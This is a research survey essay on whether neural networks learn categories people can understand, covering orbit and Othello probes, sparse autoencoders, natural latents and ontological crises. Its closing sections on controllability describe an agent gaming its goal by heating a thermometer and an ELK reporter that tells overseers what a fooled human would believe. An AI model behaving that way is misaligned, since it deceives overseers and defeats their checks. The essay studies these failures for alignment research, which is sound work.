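In the simplest version, a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting on square 1. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on square 3. Each dataset labels every square 0 or 1 at random and gives the network 100 example sequences with their labels. A network that tracks squares should give both of these sequences the same answer, whatever label square 3 has, and should often give different answers to sequences that end on different squares. This gives two scores:

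respecting states = P(same answer | same state)
distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect score on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the moves it predicted were always legal. An older type of recurrent network did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

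Tests on the board game Othello suggest what transformers learn instead. A transformer trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Its training required it only to predict legal moves, so its categories apparently suited that task better than the game as a whole. Still, it had learned a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had never trained on Othello.

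For the orbits, they compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict forces and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was

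F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even include distance. Four other samples produced four other nonsensical formulas. The oracle's predictions yielded Newton's law every time, so the formula search was not at fault. But the oracle never had to work out positions from tokens, so this comparison could not show whether the transformer went wrong there or later.

In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the coordinates of an orbit at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to identify what they were predicting. All three are also well behind current models.

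### Seven thousand unrelated places

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other in space.

The model learned to represent position only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched its token vectors for the directions that best matched real position, and the match had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

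They then varied the suspected cause in a simpler, one-dimensional problem. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the spatial map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. So the network could learn a good map, but with 7,000 bins it needed a very large amount of data to do so.

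A network that receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors fed into the next prediction and grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

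Even then, the network mostly fitted ellipses when it could use the last 100 positions. A probe could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the forces only with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the R² for the forces rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse's dimensions fell to about 0.9.

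Two positions are enough for Newton's mechanics. If a planet was at r₀ and is now at r₁, its next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step in a straight line and arrive at 2r₁ − r₀. A network with only two positions has no long stretch of curve to continue, so it has a strong reason to work out the acceleration.

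Transformers can represent forces, and none of the changes gave the network the law of gravity. The flaw that Vafa and colleagues found was real, but it came from one particular design and training method, which engineers can change.

Liu and colleagues' evidence has gaps, however. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position, whereas the suns in the earlier study had different masses. A probe can also find forces that the network doesn't use. And they thought of limiting the network to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, but a scientist studying an unknown process would not have such knowledge to draw on.

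It is also unclear whether the ellipses were a mistake. The network that used them made better long-range predictions than the one that used forces, because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that forces would be better categories in situations unlike the training data. If so, the right ontology depends on what somebody wants to predict.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

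A network can produce perfect output even when it is badly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw virtually the same picture of a skull. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its position, so running it on every pixel produces the picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by taking the same layout, starting from random weights and training it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull picture.

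Because the only input is a position, Kumar and colleagues could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, most of these pictures were symmetrical, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appeared only in the final layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

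They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network draw the left and right sides, although one rule could cover both. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it. The bred network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

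Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations in large models too. They expect the damage to be worst where training data are sparse, such as at the frontiers of science, and when a model has to keep learning. As an early sign, they cite GPT-3, which seemed to add stationery and birds in different ways. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

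GPT-4 got both sums right. Kumar and colleagues allow that it may have unified its methods of addition, or may have had enough examples to cover the gaps. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from answers alone, since the trained skull network also got every pixel right. The skull is also an unusual case, because a network that only draws one skull gains little from a rule about skulls, whereas a language model encounters addition in many forms. And ordinary training doesn't always fracture what a network learns, since it led Shai and colleagues' small transformers to factor their representations.

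Two studies from 2026, both with authors of the original hypothesis, tested it by changing the representation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked at how new training damages what a network already knows. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as

y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

with k = 1. Both sides share the slope k. If somebody trains the network only on positive numbers, first towards a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1, the negative side should follow and return. Lehman and Stanley repeated this 20 times. The hand-built network kept the negative side nearly intact, provided that the slope changed in small steps, while networks that had learned the function by ordinary training forgot much more.

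They found the same with the skull. They trained each network on only the region around the mouth, to open and then close it, for 30 cycles. The bred network preserved the rest of the face, while the ordinary one gradually corrupted it. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the bred network's organisation, both networks forgot badly.

Their best evidence comes from changing a network's internal organisation while keeping its initial picture the same. Adding spare neurons to a bred network increased forgetting, and adding more increased it further. Forgetting fell in three of four tasks when an ordinary network was trained to treat pixels as similar whenever the bred network did. For a butterfly picture, encouraging left-right symmetry inside the network reduced forgetting by 47%, while encouraging the wrong symmetry increased it. These results nearly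 meet the requirements for blaming a representation, but only for forgetting in tiny networks.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to improve a network's organisation without knowing the right regularities in advance. They added a second network to compress the first one's activity, and penalised the first for activity that the second could not reconstruct. They tested this on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps around to 3.

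A small transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. The second network typically cut this time to about a twelfth. Ordinary training also worked eventually, so in this case a poor representation caused a long delay rather than a permanent limit. Neither study tested a large language model.

### Where do large models go wrong?

Experiments with activation patching show that a wrong internal state can produce a wrong answer in larger models. Researchers run a model twice, copy an internal state from one run into the other and see how the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this method to the steps that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, writes down before answering. Replacing the internal state for one step changed the final answer to the predicted one 78% of the time, compared with 9% to 13%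 for states at random positions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a similar effect when models judge whether a solution is valid. Copying in activity from an invalid answer often reversed the verdict.

Several studies of actual errors, however, found that the model had the right information and failed to use it. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) examines cases where models receive a recording with text that contradicts it and wrongly follow the text. Replacing the model's internal state just before the answer with the one from a run without this conflict restored the correct answer about 81% of the time on average. Replacing the states for the recording itself never helped. The models had evidently processed the recording correctly, but the text overrode that information when they produced an answer.

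The format of the answer can also matter. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models were asked which of two things causes the other when the correct answer went against common sense. A probe could read the correct causal direction from their activity at least 94% of the time. The models were nearly always right when choosing between options A and B, but often wrong when answering yes or no. Replacing the final internal state corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers in one model, but a scrambled state also corrected 13, mostly by making the model more likely to say yes. The 24 corrections are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear, and the other 18 errors remained unexplained.

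*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar result for school arithmetic. When a model's written reasoning led to a wrong answer, copying one internal state from that reasoning into a new run often produced the right one. But useful states were rarer in failed attempts than in successful ones, so the representations may also have contributed to the errors.

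These figures can't be used to estimate how many errors come from representation. The audio study included only questions that the models could answer correctly from the recording, which excludes cases where they misheard it. It is also hard to distinguish a bad representation from a failure to use a good one, because the state just before an answer is a representation too. If a network doesn't divide neatly into perception and reasoning, "the model knew but didn't say" may only mean that the information was present at one layer and had less influence at the next.

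Studies that look only at answers can make an error look more like an ontology problem than the evidence warrants. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gave models a tree of invented categories with some links missing and asked for the simplest hypotheses that would explain some observations. When one link was missing and the tree was very shallow, all the models tested without worked examples were right more than 80% of the time. In harder cases, stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 also often explained the observations but missed the simplest explanation. Some models reversed a link, which is like proposing that all mammals are cats. Others ignored the tree or repeated the observations.

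Sun and Saparov did not examine any internal states, so their results can't show why a model reverses a link or ignores the tree. Reversing a link looks like a binding failure, and ignoring the tree looks like a failure to represent categories. But the prompt supplied the categories, and a model that stopped searching too early could give the same answers. A first test could be to copy in the internal state for the correct link and check whether the model then finds the simplest hypothesis.

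That test would be possible only because Sun and Saparov built the tree and know which links are missing. Liu and colleagues likewise knew to look for ellipses and forces. When a model errs about something nobody has described so exactly, researchers first have to work out what its internal states represent.

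## Can people understand the categories a machine has learned?

If all good learners arrived at roughly the same categories, it would be much easier to work out what a network's internal states represent. People could start with their own categories and expect to find most of them in the network.

### Do different networks divide the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some are trained only on pictures and others only on text. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph of a coffee spill and a written description of it are two shadows of one event. Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations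 work well for many tasks than for a few.

Researchers can compare two networks by checking which things each one represents with similar vectors. They can't compare the vectors entry by entry, because the entries have no common order and the vectors may differ in length. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar vectors, and did the same for its caption. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a coffee spill have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption, that pair scores 0.3. The two models' agreement is the average score over all the pairs.

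Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more visual tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did.

Some of the apparent convergence may come from how it is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can look more alike without sharing anything. First, many measures compare the full table of similarities among all the items, not only near neighbours. On these measures, even unrelated networks score above zero, and the score rises as their vectors have more entries relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 20 layers each give 400 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400,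 so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own descriptions, and calculating the score again. They repeated this many times and took a threshold τ that random pairings rarely exceed, usually about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

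with negative results set to zero. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. On a common measure that uses the full table, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they compared near neighbours instead, it stayed at about 0.85. So better language models matched vision models more closely in which things they placed near each other, but not in how near they placed them. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

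Agreement about neighbours is also fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car there. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models evidently share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

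Overall convergence is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated similarity still rose with model size.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that two networks may converge because both have learned the same spurious correlation. If most photographs of wolves contain snow, for example, both networks may group huskies in the snow with wolves.

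In a 2025 study, Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly by repeatedly showing models three objects and asking which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. They could give most of these a plain meaning, and the dimensions were similar, though not identical, to those behind people's choices. But the test covers only familiar objects, and it infers categories from answers. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from the internal activity of two language models without specifying which ones to look for. ELMo's activity set people apart from other things, BERT's did the same for dates, and both separated small numbers from large ones. But the method could easily miss other categories.

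### When must two sets of categories translate?

Such experiments can't guarantee that the next network will share people's categories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that would guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who use hidden variables, or latents, to explain what they observe. The two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but their latents may be completely different. Alice doesn't know what Bob's latents are, but she wants to know whether they contain the information in hers.

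Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas, but a well-stirred cup of coffee works too. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two separate spoonfuls, and let Alice's latent Λ be the temperature. It has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one spoonful from the motion of the molecules in the other. A thermometer in either spoonful gives the temperature.

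A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Bob's latents only have to meet the mediation condition, which means they must account for everything that links the spoonfuls. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can then be certain of translating Bob's latents into hers if and only if her latent is natural. Each spoonful reveals the temperature, so the spoonfuls have it in common and Bob's latents must contain it. If Alice's latent couldn't be worked out from the first spoonful, she would have no guarantee, because Bob could use the complete state of that spoonful as his latent.

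The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin may have any bias, all equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and later does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches give the same answer. On average, knowing the second answer leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with one bit for a blind guess. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first answer.

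Many useful concepts may not be natural latents. In the kitchen with two sensors, neither reading alone reveals how hot the cup is, so heat is not a natural latent of those readings. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. Alice and Bob also need a small agreement about ontology to begin with, because they have to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Proving that a translation exists also doesn't help anyone find it among billions of weights.

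The guarantee also applies in only one direction, from people's concepts to the machine's. If people's concept of temperature is natural, a machine that meets the conditions must have the information in that concept. But the machine's latents may contain much more, and people may not be able to express the rest.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect natural latents in many minds. Natural latents are the smallest summaries that account for how parts of the world are linked, so a system with limited room for information should tend to use them. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the words.

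### How a sparse autoencoder splits activity into features

To find a category in a network, researchers have to know which part of its activity to examine. One common view is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 represent a dog, while 1 and 0.5 represent an apple. Superposition works as long as few of the concepts occur at once, because a dog and a heart together might produce the same activity as an apple.

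A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activity vector a and computes a longer list s, in which most entries should be zero. It then uses s to rebuild the original vector:

s = max(0, Wa + b)
â = sD

Each entry of s is the strength of one feature, and each row of D is that feature's direction in the network's activity. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

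(distance between a and â)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in s)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

The researchers choose λ and the number of features, and both choices affect the list. Suppose all feature directions have length 1, and a network represents a cup as (1, 0), coffee as (0, 1) and a cup of coffee as (1, 1). Separate features for cups and coffee each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "cup of coffee" feature pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. If cups of coffee are common in the data and there is room for another feature, the autoencoder will tend to add this one, even if the network treats cups and coffee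 separately.

The features an autoencoder finds vary even when the settings are the same. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on formal languages in which the results also depended heavily on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Some features matched meaningful properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed. A list of features is therefore one of several possible descriptions of the network rather than a readout of its ontology, and researchers have to intervene on a feature to test whether the network uses it.

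Some features seem to be more than products of the method. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one autoencoder on four language models at once. For 88 of the 90 shared features examined, a single verbal label fitted all four models, and strengthening the feature moved every model towards the same concept. This is good evidence that the models share many describable categories. But the method is designed to look for shared features, and the paper doesn't establish that a feature plays the same causal role in each model.

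### Do single neurons have one job?

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A much-cited neuron in an early vision network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

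Cammarata thinks neurons often acquire a main job and then related ones. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activity. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

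Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares two results for the same model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. As thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything*, the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, because the figures come from different models and methods.

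Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. For example, someone who knows how the "iy" neuron developed can see one job with offshoots, but someone who has to predict when it will respond next may find a list of three jobs more useful. In a stricter test, people would have to predict a neuron's activity on new inputs from its description alone. Nanda also doubts that describing neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron's contribution may depend on which others are active.

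Even so, the neuron findings are encouraging. Researchers can list neurons without choosing λ or a number of features. The cat-and-car neuron also seemed to have no sensible category until somebody thought of pointed shapes, which are easy to understand.

### Could a network have concepts that people lack?

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether there are categories that people could not understand however long they studied them. They propose that language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Their hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call all of these "broken expectations", but that phrase might only approximate the rule the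 feature follows.

They support the idea with a counting argument. Any set of a network's possible internal states counts as a property, shared by the states in that set. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many such sets. But there are only countably many finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or code, so some properties have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and so 2^N properties. Each could be described by listing its states, but for most of them the list would be impossibly long.

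The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a dimmer switch. A dimmer with 100 positions has 2¹⁰⁰ properties, or about 10³⁰, including "is at position 3, 41 or 86". Most of these have no name, and the lamp uses none of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of states are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

The argument can't show that a real network uses any indescribable property. If a network computes a distinction, its weights and the rules for running it are a finite description of that distinction. The practical problem is that this description may be billions of numbers long and not help a reader understand the distinction.

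More usefully, they separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation if they can find it repeatedly, measure when it is active and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it if they can express what it distinguishes in human concepts. They could locate one without interpreting it, as someone can learn which key opens which door without knowing how locks work. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would have the same location and effects across many inputs, but every attempt to label it would fail or give a different answer.

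Pierucci and colleagues also have a reasonable explanation for why nobody has found one. A probe needs examples that people have already labelled, and researchers usually judge an autoencoder's features by whether they can name them. These methods will therefore mostly find familiar concepts, even if the model has unfamiliar ones too.

But failing to find a label is weak evidence that no human concept fits, as the cat-and-car neuron shows. The claim that no human concept fits is also ambiguous. It could mean that people lack the concept now but could learn it, as they learned "electric charge", or that they could never learn it. The first is very likely true of some networks, but Pierucci and colleagues give no evidence for the second.

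### Learning a concept from a machine

Chess provides a test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing only against itself, so it had no human categories to copy beyond those in the rules. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a direction only if it helped explain AlphaZero's games more than human ones, and if a weaker network could learn the concept it represented from example positions.

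Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, although nobody had defined or named the concepts for them.

This fits a definition of understanding that doesn't require words. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model m interpretable to a person h if there is a translation t such that, for every input x,

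t(m(x)) = h(t(x))

A model is interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. If this holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. A model may also be interpretable to one person and not to another. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in an unfamiliar position meets this standard for that position, even if they can't explain the move.

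The study was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practising difficult puzzles. The selection also favoured concepts that were easy to teach, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. And the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess. But the study shows that experts can learn some concepts that are new to them.

Teaching a concept requires knowing that it is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect missing concepts. They imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a traveller who goes below the surface gets closer to both poles, if the distances are measured along a sphere at the traveller's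 depth. To someone without the concept of depth, this looks like a contradiction.

To find such contradictions, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, A and B, with a feature F that an autoencoder has extracted from a network. Each similarity runs from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of [sim(A, F) × sim(B, F)]

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.7 to depth. The product of the two similarities to depth is +0.42, which conflicts in sign with the −0.5, and the strength of the frustration is 0.42. The method worked only when the similarities gave more weight to directions that affect the network's uncertain decisions. Ordinary angles between the directions did not reveal the problem.

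In simulations, a model restricted to known concepts was less accurate when a hidden concept contradicted the expected relations than when it reinforced them. An unrestricted network did about equally well in both cases. Parisini and colleagues then used 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with intensity. Frustration between positive and negative sentiment was higher when the model lacked the concept of intensity than when it had it. They found the same effect when they withheld a concept for solid-coloured wings from a model of gull and tern photographs.

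The evidence from real data is weak. Both tests gave a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and each compared ten training runs whose data overlapped, which weakens the evidence further. Parisini and colleagues also knew which concept was missing, because they had removed it themselves. The method would not detect a missing concept that fits the expected relations, and its results may change with the autoencoder's settings. When it finds a conflict, it identifies a feature but not what the feature means. The believer in a flat Earth would still have to examine the places where the feature is strong and come up with the idea of depth.

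## Does a mismatch of categories make a system uncontrollable?

Someone with no concept of depth could still give orders to a submarine's crew, but the orders would never mention depth. People whose machine uses categories that they lack will leave similar gaps in their instructions. According to the last part of the ontology-limitation thesis, such gaps prevent people from controlling the machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

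1. People state goals and instructions in human categories.
2. The machine selects actions using its own categories.
3. The translation between the two is incomplete, or changes as the machine learns.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will do what people meant.

If "guarantee" means certainty in every possible situation, the conclusion follows, but nobody has that certainty about a car's brakes either. To show that the machine is uncontrollable, one also has to show that the gaps affect something important and that people can't catch the resulting mistakes in time.

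Brian Cantwell Smith gives a reason to expect trouble even when a system's categories match ours. In Scientific American, Smith asks why people trust adults rather than children with childcare. A child who has let a disaster happen might protest, "But I did everything you said!" Smith answers that no list of instructions, however long, covers everything that matters. Parents who tell a ten-year-old to keep the baby away from the stove may not think to mention the hot iron. The ten-year-old knows what an iron is, so the parents could have stated this wish but didn't. Parents usually solve the problem by finding a sitter with more sense. Language models can also infer many unstated wishes, because they have learned from text what people usually want.

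### When the terms of a goal disappear

The third premise looks strongest when a machine replaces its whole model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, with higher scores for better states. Programmers write the rule using the agent's first ontology. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, it may not contain the states the rule refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer apply the definition.

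De Blanc works through a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost cell has a value of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a translation that gives, for each new cell, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The value of a new cell s is then

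new value of s = Σ P(old cell o | s) × old value of o

A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent is in new cell 4. One can translate this into the old model, predict there what a step to the right will do, and translate the result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent sees. De Blanc's program started with random translations in both directions and adjusted them little by little to reduce the total disagreement. The best of ten runs gave this result:

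| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand one step short of that end, cell 4 would have a value of 1 and cell 3 about 0.5.

The translation is only approximate. A step to the right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4, but going through the old model gives this only a 36% probability. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and takes too much computation for large ontologies.

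It also matches states by how they behave, which may not be what people care about. Suppose a robot guards a painting, and its new model distinguishes the original from a perfect copy. Both correspond to the old state "painting on the wall", so the robot would value them equally. Neither model contains information about which one the owner wants.

De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions don't change. But a thermometer reading is only a proxy for a warm room, and the agent could raise the reading by holding a match to the thermometer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining the goal over the model of the environment that the agent learns. That definition requires some assumptions about the environment, so part of the translation problem remains.

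An ontological crisis is not inevitable, however. An agent whose expectations and goal share one fixed ontology never abandons it. If the ontology is flexible enough, the agent will describe new discoveries in the old terms, however awkwardly, and its goal will keep its meaning. Some concepts should also survive a change of model. Temperature is the main example in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. A quantum model that meets the theorem's conditions must still contain the information about temperature, even if it never mentions atoms. People used to think heat was a fluid, and they still wanted warm houses after physicists showed that it wasn't.

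Developers train a large language model on examples and ratings rather than writing its goals as values for a list of states. The danger is that the model learns a category that fits all of the examples and ratings but extends to new cases in a way nobody intended.

### Two reporters with the same answers

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analysed this danger in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People could choose a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond in its place, but the video would look the same if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, since predicting the video requires information about the picture.

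To get at this information, the developers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases in which people know the answer. It might learn to translate what the predictor represents, or it might learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe:

| What happens | What the video shows | Translator | Simulator of a person |
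|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score. Adding cases of the third kind could make things worse, because people fooled by the picture would label them "yes", which would reward the simulator. As with the two sensors in the kitchen, more data of the same kind will not distinguish between the two accounts.

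Choosing the simpler reporter may give the developers the wrong one. If the predictor is huge and organised in an unfamiliar way, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person who watches a video. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and, for each one, described a conceivable case in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces the simulator. Researchers can test a particular reporter by staging hidden thefts, but this covers only the tricks they think of.

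### Could a translator extend itself?

A more ambitious argument tries to show that no automatic method can translate categories safely. Suppose a method guaranteed that its reporter would never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and would correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled. The developers could add that case to the training data and run the method again, and the new reporter would have to cover at least one more. If they could always find a predictor with the necessary information, this process would stop only when it had covered every case.

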